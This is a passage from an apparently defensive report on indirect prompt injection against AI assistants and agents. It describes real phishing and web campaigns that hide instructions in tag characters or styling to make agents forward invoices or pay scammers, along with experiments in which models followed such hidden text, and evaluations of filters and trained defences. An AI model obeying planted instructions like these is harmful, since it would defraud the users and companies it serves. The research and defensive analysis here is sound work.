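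Google's position has some merit. An attacker can also put false meeting details in an invitation in plain sight, and removing invisible characters would not stop that. If the assistant only passes on the false details, the harm depends on what the user then does. Google had also worked to prevent data leaks. Tenable, a security company that found other injection flaws in Gemini, noticed that Gemini no longer displayed images from web addresses in its replies. Attackers could use such images to send data to their own server.

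FireTail's argument seems stronger, though. People resist social engineering by looking at the message and judging whether it makes sense. In the calendar example, a suspicious user who checks the original entry finds nothing wrong, and may trust Gemini's version more as a result. Google also assumes that the assistant only talks to the user. If it can send email or change a calendar, an attacker who injects an instruction may not need to persuade anyone.

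Other companies decided differently. Sourcegraph fixed its coding agent, Amp, after Rehberger reported that it followed instructions in tag characters. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* notes that many applications have this weakness if the underlying model can read such characters. Application developers can therefore deal with it without waiting for the model's vendor. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger reported a similar flaw in Amazon's coding assistant to Amazon Web Services (AWS) on July 5, 2025. AWS's guidance, *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, says that application developers should defend against tag characters.

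FireTail's tests support the same conclusion. Some of the assistants it tried were affected and others were not, so a large commercial product could evidently resist the characters. The reports of Google's refusal date from October 2025 and are not evidence of how Gemini handles tag characters now. A developer building on Gemini would do better to test it than to rely on either side's statement from that month.

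### Web pages that asked agents for money

Researchers found the flaws in Copilot and Gemini before any attacker was known to have used them. In 2026, security firms began to publish reports of attempts by real attackers. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published that July, describes two sets of malicious websites. Zscaler sells cloud security, and its report ends with the name its own platform uses when it detects these pages.

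One site posed as documentation for a Python library. The attacker filled it with search terms so that agents looking for help with the library would find it. Text placed off-screen and in the structured data meant for search engines presented a $3 licence as the routine way to fix an error. People who opened the site in a browser also saw the options to pay by card or cryptocurrency, so the scam did not depend on agents alone. Zscaler found ten GitHub repositories from the same attacker that linked to similar sites.

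Zscaler then built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the models paid. Zscaler set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the most an attacker could gain, so the result is close to a worst case. The test shows that some models would pay if a developer let them spend freely, so Zscaler overstates the outcome when it calls it "measurable real-world impact".

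The scam's small price may matter more than the number of models. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the payments of $1 to $5 may be deliberately small enough to avoid fraud alerts and fit within an agent's spending limit. If so, a list of approved payees would protect against this scam better than a limit on each payment, which would do little.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to treat it as the official site. Zscaler gave the same 26 models pages to sort into trusted and untrusted. When the real DeBank site was among the pages, every model marked the fake as untrusted. Without the real site, one model marked the fake as trusted when it appeared with other sources, and a different model did so when it appeared alone. A developer whose agent handles money could therefore supply the official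 website addresses in advance instead of having the agent search for them.

Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search could have caught the DeBank imitation, which told the model to disregard its earlier directions, but it could easily have missed the more dangerous attack, the fake documentation, which described a payment as a normal step in setting up software.

### Phishing emails written for two readers

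On October 7, 2026, the email security company Barracuda reported a phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their AI assistants. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the sample email looked like internal correspondence. It had the same sender and recipient address and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on sender reputation.

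In one attack, an email contained a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, and a hidden instruction for the recipient's AI assistant. Security software often can't inspect such attachments, and opening this one would lead to stolen credentials or malware. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in a summary and send them back to it.

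This attack only requires the assistant to write a misleading summary that the recipient then acts on. Taking away the assistant's tools would not help, because it does not have to send anything or run any code. The recipient might still notice that a colleague had no reason to send a locked file, but a summary that calls the message urgent makes this less likely.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's account describes what the instruction could do but reports no effect on any recipient. A separate 2026 demonstration, covered by ReversingLabs, offers some evidence that the method can work. Researchers at X-Labs altered the summary of an email without the recipient realising that the original contained hidden instructions. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's project on generative AI, called their work "a good educational demonstration" of a problem known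 almost from the start.

Barracuda has a commercial interest in these attacks because it sells email security. Its earlier report on attacks against AI tools, *Threat Spotlight* (2025), also advertised its email protection suite. Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) covers a product launch in June, where the chief executive said that AI had made email a much bigger target. The October sample is still real, and developers can follow Barracuda's main advice without buying its products. It recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters before a model reads the message, and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to suppliers' details.

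### The invoice fraud of October 22

Two weeks later, Sublime Security, another email security company, caught a campaign that closely resembled the invoice example. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarises the company's findings. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts, and carried invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity supplier. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the target company, included an invented chain of earlier replies, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

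The attacker had also hidden an instruction for any agent that read the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF to an address at the target company that looked like the accounts payable department's. The attacker used styling to make the instruction invisible on the page and also wrote it in tag characters.

Because that address was inside the company, a rule against forwarding to outside addresses would not have blocked the message. The same rule would have stopped the attack in the invoice example, where the assistant would have sent company correspondence to an outsider. If the agent had forwarded the message from the controller's mailbox, the accounts payable clerk would have received an invoice that a senior colleague had apparently passed on for payment. A confirmation screen would have shown the controller an address at their own company, which few people would question.

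David C's rule on privileges would have stopped the forwarding, because a stranger cannot send mail from the controller's account.

Sublime tested several models on the message. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent does not mention any model that forwarded the email or any company that paid.

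Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, the page for the relevant product, lists an October 21 announcement about stopping injection in email, dated the day before the campaign, and the October 26 report on the invoices. A company would naturally publish its best example soon after such an announcement, but readers who see the two together may think such emails are common, although Sublime's earlier work suggests otherwise.

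### Most injected email is aimed at the spam filter

In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026), Scholten and Filar wrote that almost all the prompt injection Sublime had seen in real email tried to make AI security tools judge a message harmless. These attacks targeted the scanner that decides whether to deliver an email, not the assistant that summarises it afterwards. Sublime's product page calls attacks on scanners "indirect" and attacks on agents "direct", though both are indirect in the usual sense.

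Even these attacks were rare, making up less than 1% of the phishing that Sublime Security observed, according to Paubox's summary of Sublime's research from May. Some contained no instruction. In one of Sublime's examples, the attacker copied text from a genuine newsletter into a scam email to make it look harmless to a classifier, which is closer to hiding keywords in a résumé than to planting a command.

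SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify the message as benign. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* describes a less clear case, quoting a researcher who found odd, prompt-like text in another 2025 phishing email and said it might have been noise or a false flag.

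Developers who add a scanner that uses a language model to protect an assistant give attackers a second model to target. The scanner is itself an LLM application, and it has to read the most hostile text a company receives.

### Invisible characters in email and in READMEs

The October invoice fraud doesn't contradict Nakibly and Babo, who searched two million GitHub READMEs and found only one instruction in invisible characters. A much larger set of emails helps to explain why.

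Microsoft's email security team wrote a rule to detect tag characters in messages, expecting it to find hidden instructions for AI systems. The first version kept flagging harmless emails that contained the flags of England, Scotland or Wales, because Unicode builds those three emoji from tag characters (Microsoft, 2026). After the flags were excluded, most of the remaining matches were messages from security researchers or characters left over from mail systems.

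On February 9, 2026, the daily count of flagged messages rose from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million. It peaked at 2.37 million later that month and stayed high on weekdays until mid-May. About 96% of the flagged volume came from senders whose names suggested business loans. When Microsoft examined a sample, it found no hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the word would not find it. Microsoft reports that other layers of its protection, such as checks on the sender's reputation, flagged more than 99% of the messages.

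Invisible characters turned up far more often than invisible instructions in both emails and READMEs. Microsoft found the characters in millions of emails and saw no instructions in its sample, although a sample could miss a few hundred messages like those Sublime caught. One campaign proves that attackers have used the method in email, but it doesn't show how often, and the rate could be as low as it is in READMEs.

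There are also reasons to expect more tag characters in email than in READMEs. Anyone can email a financial controller, whereas the maintainers who write READMEs seldom want to attack their own visitors. Email senders also have to get past a filter, and README maintainers do not. In the October invoices, styling already hid the instruction from the person reading, so the tag characters weren't needed for that, and Sublime treated them as an attempt at evasion. On GitHub, an HTML comment is enough to hide text from readers, which may be why nearly all the READMEs with hidden text for AI systems used one.

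Hiding instructions in tag characters can also help the defender, because legitimate email rarely contains these characters except in the three flags. Microsoft therefore recommends treating them as a strong warning sign and removing them before any AI system reads the message. Removing them would have taken the instruction out of the October invoices even if nobody had recognised the fraud.

### Looking for confirmed losses

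The cryptocurrency wallet on the fake documentation site is the closest thing to evidence of financial loss in these cases. It had received payments, but Zscaler found that they were larger than the amount the site requested and suggests that the attacker may have used the same wallet in earlier scams. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another AI-generated entry in the incident monitor, nevertheless says that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Zscaler's report does not support that claim, because the only payments it attributes to agents took place in Zscaler's own sandbox.

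Published cases are a poor way to estimate how often attacks happen or succeed, so losses may well have occurred elsewhere. Researchers tend to test well-known products, and a flaw in Copilot gets news coverage that the same flaw in a small shop's chatbot would not. Security firms can report only the messages their products caught, and they have little reason to write about a clumsy injection that every model ignored.

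Emails that target both a person and an AI agent make attacks even harder to count. If a company had paid one of the $88,000 invoices after its agent forwarded the email, the accounts department would have found a convincing invoice, an impersonated executive and a clerk who paid too quickly. Since those findings would fully explain an ordinary fraud, the company would probably have recorded it as one without checking the email for hidden text.

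## Experiments with text people cannot see, and the filters that remove it

Incident reports seldom show whether hidden text changed what a model did, because nobody has a copy of the same email without the hidden text to compare. In an experiment, researchers can hide a harmless instruction of their own, run the same task with and without it, and see whether the reply changes. They can also check whether the hidden text reaches the model at all.

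### Hidden answers to trivia questions

*Reverse CAPTCHA*, a March 2026 paper by the independent researcher Marcus Graves, tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would follow instructions written in invisible characters. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and added a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. If a model replied with only that answer, it had read and followed the hidden text. Graves tried two ways of writing the instruction invisibly, one of which used tag characters. The 8,308 replies included some to questions without hidden text.

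Each model answered with and without a tool for running Python code:

| Model | Followed the hidden instruction without the tool | Followed it with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because a model that can run code can write a short program to turn invisible characters back into letters. Many coding agents have this ability, and removing it would make them much less useful.

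These averages overstate the risk from an ordinary web page. In three-quarters of the hidden-text cases, the system prompt told the model that invisible characters were present, and in half it also explained how to decode them. When the prompt gave no such help, models followed the hidden instruction in at most 1.1% of trials without the tool and in 0% to 11% with it. With both the tool and the help, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%. Graves accepts that the high figures mainly measure whether a model can decode hidden text when told to.

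The rates without decoding help fit an attack through a web page better, because whoever writes the page can't normally add anything to the system prompt. The higher rates with help are relevant to an agent with third-party tools, because an attacker who supplies a tool through the Model Context Protocol also writes its description and could put decoding help there.

Graves also compared polite hidden instructions with blunt ones that tried to override everything before them. Two models followed the blunt ones less often, two followed them more often, and one showed no clear difference. The increases may have little to do with the wording, because every blunt instruction came with full decoding help and a third of the polite ones came with none. The decreases are harder to explain by decoding help, and Graves suggests that those two models had learned to resist openly hostile language.

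A larger limitation of the experiment, as a test of indirect injection, is that the hidden text was inside the user's own question, and vendors train models to obey user messages. The same characters in a retrieved email might have less effect. However, Graves graded strictly and did not count a reply as following the hidden instruction if it gave both the correct answer and the hidden one.

### Tests from the summer of 2026

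Both vendors have since replaced these models. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) tested several later models in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* while developing a tool for teachers. The tool adds an instruction, written in tag characters, to an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the chatbot may follow the instruction and put a telltale marker in its reply.

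On August 5, 2026, three models from two vendors produced the marker in all 18 trials, six for each model, when the researchers simply submitted the assignment. The rate in Graves's test was only 1.1%. The newer models may be better at reading tag characters, but the tasks also differed. A model could add the marker and still do the assignment properly, whereas Graves counted only replies in which the hidden answer had replaced the correct one. With only six trials per model, a perfect score is also compatible with a true rate not much above half. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model will ignore invisible characters just because no one has explained them.

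The researchers then added a visible user request for an answer with no reminders or signatures. The two larger models still produced the marker in 11 of 12 trials. The smaller model left it out every time.

Two other vendors' chat products did not follow the instruction. The first answered as though nothing was hidden, and the second warned the user about the hidden characters and summarised the instruction they contained. The warning shows that the characters reached the second product's model. The first product's reply is harder to interpret, because the vendor may have removed the characters, the tokenizer may have lost them, or the model may have received them and not acted on them. Aiersilan and colleagues think the vendor removed them, probably in the chat product itself. If so, a developer who sends text directly to the same vendor's model might not get that protection.

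Protection can vary among one vendor's products. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrated hidden text in a skill, a file of instructions an agent uses for a particular task. By February 10, 2026, about a week after the demonstration first worked, the vendor's coding agent was detecting the invisible characters and refusing. The vendor's web chat showed no such protection when checked at about the same time. Vendors can change this behaviour without notice, so developers have a more dependable defence if their own application filters the text.

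### Hidden text in ordinary letters

Three small demonstrations used ordinary letters that a reader couldn't see. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions, five of them hidden. When Saxton asked an AI system about the bins, the program that extracted the page's text dropped the instruction in an HTML comment and the one in an image's alternative text (a description for people who can't see the image). The visible instruction and the three hidden by the page's styling reached the model.

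The extractor ignored the page's styling, so the model received the real price of a subscription, £52, and a few lines later an instruction to say it was free. The system gave the right price through all three routes Saxton tried, listed the four instructions as untrusted, and carried out none of them. Three successes on one page are weak evidence of the model's reliability. The extraction result is more useful, but it depends on the program. An agent that reads the stored text of a GitHub issue, for example, does receive the comments.

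A PDF can contain machine-readable text that doesn't match the page a person sees. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, used such text to test a less obvious kind of instruction. Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical, with five numbered questions and an optional challenge, but the text layer of one also contained a sixth question. Howard gave both versions to each of two AI assistants, in separate sessions, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both assistants solved the sixth question when it was there, and both noted that it wasn't part of the visible quiz.

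The altered file also contained stranger requests, such as one for the assistant to identify itself. Neither assistant visibly complied with these requests, which looked like an attack, but both accepted the text that looked like more homework. With only one run per assistant and version, Howard can't say how often this happens. It did no harm here because each answer sheet included a note about the extra question, but that note might have gone unnoticed if another program had read the answers instead of a person.

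Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports a third demonstration, run by a marketing specialist in June 2026. The test page contained a review of nonexistent earbuds and an off-screen instruction to praise them. According to server logs, nine of the twelve assistants fetched the page. One obeyed the instruction, and three warned the user about it. Nearly all the assistants were tested only once, so the results can't be used to rank them, but an openly worded instruction still worked on one consumer product.

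### Nine characters on the screen, sixteen in storage

Invisible characters are easier to remove than text hidden by styling, because software can identify them without displaying the page. Microsoft gives two examples from its work on email. A line combining them might contain the word "funding", with one invisible tag character inside it, followed by a space and the flag of Wales.

| What the reader sees | What the email stores | Characters seen | Code points stored |
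|---|---|---|---|
| The word "funding" | Seven letters, with a tag character after the third | 7 | 8 |
| A space | A space | 1 | 1 |
| The flag of Wales | A plain black flag, five tag letters that identify Wales, and a closing tag character | 1 | 7 |
| **Whole line** | | **9** | **16** |

Comparing the totals shows that the text contains invisible characters, but not whether they belong there. Six of the seven extra code points turn a black flag into the Welsh flag. The seventh serves only to get the word past a filter, as in the business-loan emails.

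A filter that removes every tag character restores the word "funding" but turns the flag black, leaving nine code points. If the filter exempts the exact sequences for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, it removes only the tag character inside "funding", leaving 15 code points and a line that looks the same as before.

This line contains no instructions. A hidden sentence would need many tag characters, usually in an unbroken run. Software can decode them and show the text to a person.

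### Building the filter

A developer can build a character filter in six steps.

1. List the characters the application needs. These are the letters, digits and punctuation of the languages it handles, plus the few invisible characters those languages require. AWS takes the opposite approach in its guidance, which names one range, the tag characters, and removes it. That is simpler and breaks less text, but it leaves other invisible characters in place, including those in Graves's other method. A list of permitted characters also excludes those the developer has never heard of.
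2. Put the text into the form the model will receive, then remove or flag every character that isn't on the list. Web pages, emails and documents often store characters in coded form, so an invisible character may appear only after the application has decoded the file.
3. Repeat the check until it changes nothing. AWS's sample code for Java does this because removing one invisible character can bring leftover fragments together and create another. Any later conversion, such as unpacking an attachment or turning a document into plain text, needs a new check too.
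4. Apply the filter to everything that enters the context. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* points out that hidden characters can arrive in a file or a tool result. Skills, tool descriptions, retrieved passages and saved memories need the same treatment.
5. Run the filter before any detector. Microsoft explains that an invisible character can change how a tokenizer divides a word, so a classifier may no longer receive the familiar tokens it learned from. Cleaning the text first gives the detector the same words that a person would read.
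6. Keep a record of what the filter removed and where it came from, and let the user see it.

The fourth step is easy to miss in AWS's guidance. In its example, a mail assistant receives an email containing a hidden instruction to delete the user's inbox. Yet when AWS discusses the limits of its code, it describes removing characters from "user prompts". A developer who called the function only on what the user typed would leave the email unfiltered, repeating the mistake in the invoice example.

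Other software along the way is unlikely to remove hidden text. Aiersilan and colleagues sent it through email, word processors, PDF export, workplace chat and three online learning systems, all of which preserved it. The exceptions they found were a social network and some versions of a phone's notes application.

The record in the sixth step matters because the model often doesn't mention a planted instruction. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded papers, most of which contained an instruction to award full marks. The frontier models of the time mostly resisted the instruction but mentioned it in only 1.4% of trials. Once a filter has removed hidden text, the model can't report it, so the application has to report it instead.

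An application doesn't need to interrupt the user every time it finds invisible characters. Embrace The Red scanned two public collections of skills and found that the invisible characters were mostly parts of ordinary emoji, along with a few test cases for security scanners. The application can simply log those. A long run of tag characters that spells out words should trigger an alert that shows the decoded text to a person. The application should keep that text out of later contexts, or the alert will deliver the hidden instruction to a model.

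Blocking the whole message may work better for some applications. AWS describes how customers can set its Guardrails product to reject text that contains tag characters, and advises them to test the setting on their normal traffic first. Blocking might suit an inbox that accepts only supplier invoices, but in a customer service inbox it could reject a complaint that includes a Scottish flag emoji, because that emoji is encoded with tag characters.

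For agents that can run code, Graves also suggests flagging any program the agent writes to decode invisible characters. A mail assistant has little reason to write such a program, but a security researcher's coding agent may well need to, so the check would need an exception there.

Developers can also have a model restate the text and give only the restatement to a second session. In the test by Aiersilan and colleagues, this stopped the marker in all 18 trials, and none of the restatements contained tag characters. But the restating model still receives the hidden text and could repeat the request in visible words. Restating also requires an extra model call and may lose details. A fixed filter avoids these problems and gives the same result each time.

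### What a filter can damage

Removing tag characters does little harm. It turns some flag emoji black, but AWS reasonably expects this to have little effect on most business uses. Removing other invisible characters can do more harm, because ordinary spelling depends on some of them.

Persian writers use an invisible character to stop two letters inside a word from joining, so removing it changes the word's shape and can make it look misspelled. Text that mixes Arabic with English or numbers may need invisible marks to display in the right order. Several Indian scripts use invisible joiners to select the correct form of a letter combination. Many emoji are made of simpler emoji connected by joiners, so removing the joiners can turn a family into a row of separate people.

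Graves therefore advises against removing every zero-width character and recommends looking for the patterns that hidden messages use. Developers can combine this with a list of permitted characters if the list accounts for context. The filter could keep a single joiner between two letters of a script that uses it, or inside a recognised emoji, and remove a long run of joiners from an English sentence. Such rules take more work than deleting a range of characters, and people who read the languages concerned should test them, because a developer who tests only English messages won't notice damage to text in other languages.

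Developers can limit the damage by filtering only the copy that goes to the model. The user's email or document then stays intact, and the worst result is that the model receives a misspelled Persian word or a black flag. This works well for summaries and searches, but if the assistant edits the document and saves its own version, the user's file will lose the filtered characters too.

### Instructions that pass through the filter

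A character filter would not have removed any of Saxton's six instructions. They were all in ordinary letters, which the filter has to keep.

PDFs can hide text in much the same ways as web pages, as *PhantomLint* (2025) describes. Extracting the text usually removes the signs that it was hidden, so an application should check for hidden text while it still has the original file.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested how much access to the original file helps a detector find hidden instructions. They generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and included harmless files that closely matched the altered ones. A detector that used both the file's structure and its text classified 95.9% of a balanced test set correctly. An existing detector that received only the extracted text missed many of the instructions.

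Another model that used only the text got a perfect score, but further checks suggested it had learned quirks of how the researchers made the files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim their own detector would do as well on real documents.

Microsoft's email protection can also take a picture of a message and use optical character recognition (OCR) to read the words. OCR doesn't pick up text that isn't visible in the picture, whether the author hid it with invisible characters or with styling. A developer could prepare text for an assistant the same way, though OCR takes longer than ordinary extraction and may misread a digit in an account number. The developer could instead use OCR only to check the extracted text, much as one of the résumé detectors did.

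None of these methods removes a visible instruction. Wanjura and colleagues put their instructions in papers as ordinary text, which a character filter would not have removed. These instructions raised the average score by only 2.6 percentage points across the frontier models, but by nearly 20 points on a smaller, older model.

The fake earbud review also contained a visible claim, with no evidence or named source, that the battery failed after about three months. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, four repeated the claim as fact. Neither a character filter nor a comparison with the displayed page would have caught the claim, because every visitor could read it.

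## Tests of defences that rely on a model: detection, marking and training

Most planted instructions consist of ordinary words, which a character filter has to let through. Developers therefore usually rely on a model to judge whether a sentence in a supplier's email is part of the invoice or an instruction to the assistant. They can have a separate model screen the text, mark the text so that the main model can tell where it came from, or choose a main model whose vendor has trained it to ignore instructions in outside text such as emails.

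### How the defences work

A detector scores a piece of text, and the application blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to produce the score. Some early detectors measured how improbable the wording was, because an injected passage may not fit the text around it. Others asked a model whether the text contained an injection. Another approach tells a model to do a small task, such as repeating a certain string, and puts the suspect text after that instruction. If the model fails to repeat the string, the suspect text has probably diverted it from the task.

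Newer detectors learn from examples or examine the main model's internal activity. Meta trained PromptGuard, a small language model, to tell clean text from malicious text. Attention Tracker checks whether the main model's attention (the weight it gives to each earlier token) shifts from the instruction it should follow to something in the data.

Marking leaves outside text in the context and labels it as data. With delimiters, the application puts a tag before and after the text. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, can spread the label through the whole text, for example by putting a marker between the words, so that no part looks like the developer's writing. Marking still depends on the model treating the labelled text as data, which the label does not force it to do.

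Training changes the model itself. The trainer takes an ordinary example, such as a question about a document, inserts an unrelated instruction into the document, and teaches the model to answer as if the instruction weren't there. StruQ does this with the user's instruction and the data in separate fields. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to the same input and trains the model to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows the injection. The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI built into GPT-4o mini, ranks more than two sources by authority, so that a system prompt outranks text from lower-ranked sources.

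A developer can add a detector or delimiters to any model, including one that runs on a vendor's servers. Training requires access to the model's weights, so most developers get this protection only by choosing a model that already has it.

### What a test measures

AgentDojo is a widely used test for agents, with simulated banking, travel, office and Slack accounts. Each attacked run pairs a user task with an injected task. In the banking setting, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to transfer money to someone else. A program then checks what the agent did. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used 949 such pairs and counted an attack as successful if the agent made the malicious tool call.

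The attack success rate means little without a measure of usefulness, because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. Testers therefore also run the user tasks without an attack and count how many the agent completes. Many also count how many it completes during an attack, since an injection can stop the agent from finishing the user's task even if the attacker gains nothing.

AgentDojo has become less informative as models have improved. In *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in only 13.3% of attacked runs. A defence can't improve much on that, so good and mediocre defences get similar scores. The standard attacks are also fixed and public. They are useful for comparing defences under identical conditions, but a real attacker who fails can change the message.

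Scoring is also difficult. AgentDojo may understate the harm because it checks for the attacker's exact goal, so an agent that sends the wrong file to the attacker may pass. Chen and colleagues added a broader measure, which also counts any attacked run in which the agent makes a tool call that can change something, such as sending a message. The undefended agent scored 53.9% on this measure, but that figure overstates the harm because many user tasks legitimately require such calls.

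### Retesting defences that had looked successful

StruQ and SecAlign reported attack success close to zero, mostly from tests in which a single injected instruction asked for one fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues retested the released models on a wider range of tasks. For seven language tasks, such as summarising and spam detection, they scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it did the user's task without an attack and on how well it did the injected task.

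| Model | User's task, no attack | Injected task, known hand-written attack | Injected task, automated attack | Injected task, automated attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

StruQ and SecAlign both worked well against the hand-written attack. StruQ gave no protection against the adapted attack, while SecAlign roughly halved the score. On a second set of tasks, made from exam questions, SecAlign's score under the adapted attack was 0.88. Both models also became noticeably worse at ordinary work.

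The automated attacks took a lot of computing, so Jia and colleagues ran them on only 50 pairs of tasks in the first set and 25 in the second. The attacks also needed access to the model's internals, which an outsider attacking a commercial model wouldn't have. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to what an attack hidden in a supplier's invoice would achieve, but they show that the same defence can score near zero on one attack and near one on another.

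GPT-4o mini did badly even against the known attack. It scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the injected tasks in the two sets, about as high as its 0.71 and 0.73 on the users' own tasks. The placement of the text may be part of the reason. Jia and colleagues describe a prompt as an instruction followed directly by data, and if both went in as the user's message, the data ranked no lower than the instruction. Many of the chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined would cause the same problem.

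The detectors made opposite errors. PromptGuard caught every injection in both sets but also flagged 89% of the clean texts in one and 84% in the other. Even if a detector flagged only 1% of clean messages, a company that receives 10,000 emails a day would block about 100 legitimate ones. Attention Tracker flagged no clean texts but missed 69% of the injections in the exam questions. It ranked injected texts above clean ones almost perfectly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Researchers who report only the quality of the ranking, as some do, would miss this problem. When Jia and colleagues adapted their attack to Attention Tracker, it missed 66% to 100% of the injections, and the model did the injected task in every text that got past it.

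*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, makes the same case more broadly. According to its subtitle, stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Peng and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that trained models remain highly vulnerable to such attacks. Anthropic cites it when warning that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

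### Training that judges one token at a time

Peng and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, think earlier training methods failed partly because they gave each response a single grade. A model often answers the user's question and then also follows the injected instruction, and a single grade doesn't identify which part of the response was wrong.

Their method, SecOPD, grades every token. The model being trained, called the student, receives a document with a planted instruction and writes a response. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives the same document without the instruction and estimates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. The grade for a token is

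A = log P(token, according to the teacher) − log P(token, according to the student).

Suppose the student gives a word from the injected part a probability of 0.5, and the teacher, whose context doesn't include the injection, gives it 0.001. The grade is log(0.001/0.5), or about −6.2, so training makes that word much less likely. If both give a word in the real answer a probability of 0.5, the grade is 0 and training leaves that word's probability unchanged. The injection can't hijack the teacher because the researchers leave it out of the teacher's context. They can do this only in training, where they planted the instruction themselves.

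SecOPD was compared with two other kinds of training on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. One was Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, and the other was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that gives each response a single reward. In the adaptive test, each defended model faced a separate attacking model that had been trained against it and was allowed ten tries per example.

| Training | Attack success, fixed attacks on text tasks | Attack success, trained attacker on text tasks | Attack success, fixed attacks in AgentDojo | Average usefulness on seven tests |
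|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

GRPO did best on AgentDojo, and the other two methods had similar results there. But the trained attacker beat Meta-SecAlign ten times as often as it beat SecOPD. Some of the difference between the two tests may come from their tasks, because AgentDojo involves tool calls and the trained attacker worked only on text. For the same reason, the attacker's 9.0% success rate against SecOPD doesn't measure how often such an attacker could get a SecOPD agent to send an email.

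SecOPD also depends on the application to label which text is trusted, so it would not help with an instruction that a user unknowingly pasted into their own message. It trains the model to respond as though the injection weren't there, so the model doesn't learn to tell the user about it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this could hamper detectors that read a model's reasoning. They also expect that stronger attacks may break their model.

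*Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its method, InstruCoT, trains a model to write out every instruction it finds in the context and decide whether each one conflicts with the system prompt before it responds. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained this way, resisted an average of 92.5% of attempts to change their behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to extract private information and 90.9% of attempts to produce harmful output. The test used seven established kinds of attack, so these figures are best compared with the fixed-attack results in the table above.

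InstruCoT's written reasoning could help a developer who wants a record of what the model found. Its standard for rejecting an instruction is less suited to the invoice example. A mail assistant's system prompt presumably allows it to forward mail, so a hidden request to forward an invoice doesn't obviously conflict with that prompt.

### Adding more defences

Since every defence misses some attacks, developers might reasonably use several. Chen and colleagues tested 13 defences in AgentDojo, alone and in combinations of up to four. They ran each combination 40 times without an attack and 240 times with one.

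| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success, fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% |
| Delimiters and a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% |
| Spotlighting and one cleaner of tool results | 57.5% | 70.8% | 2.9% |
| Spotlighting, two cleaners of tool results and a check on tool calls | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

The four-defence stack stopped every attack, mainly by preventing the agent from working. The agent completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences. In the stacks they examined, markers added by one defence could corrupt a file's identifier, so the next tool couldn't find the file. A cleaner could remove evidence that a later check needed to approve a legitimate action. Each defence worked as intended, so testing them separately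 would not have revealed the problem. Fixing how each defence passed text to the next raised task completion from 5% to 35%, while attack success stayed at 0.0%.

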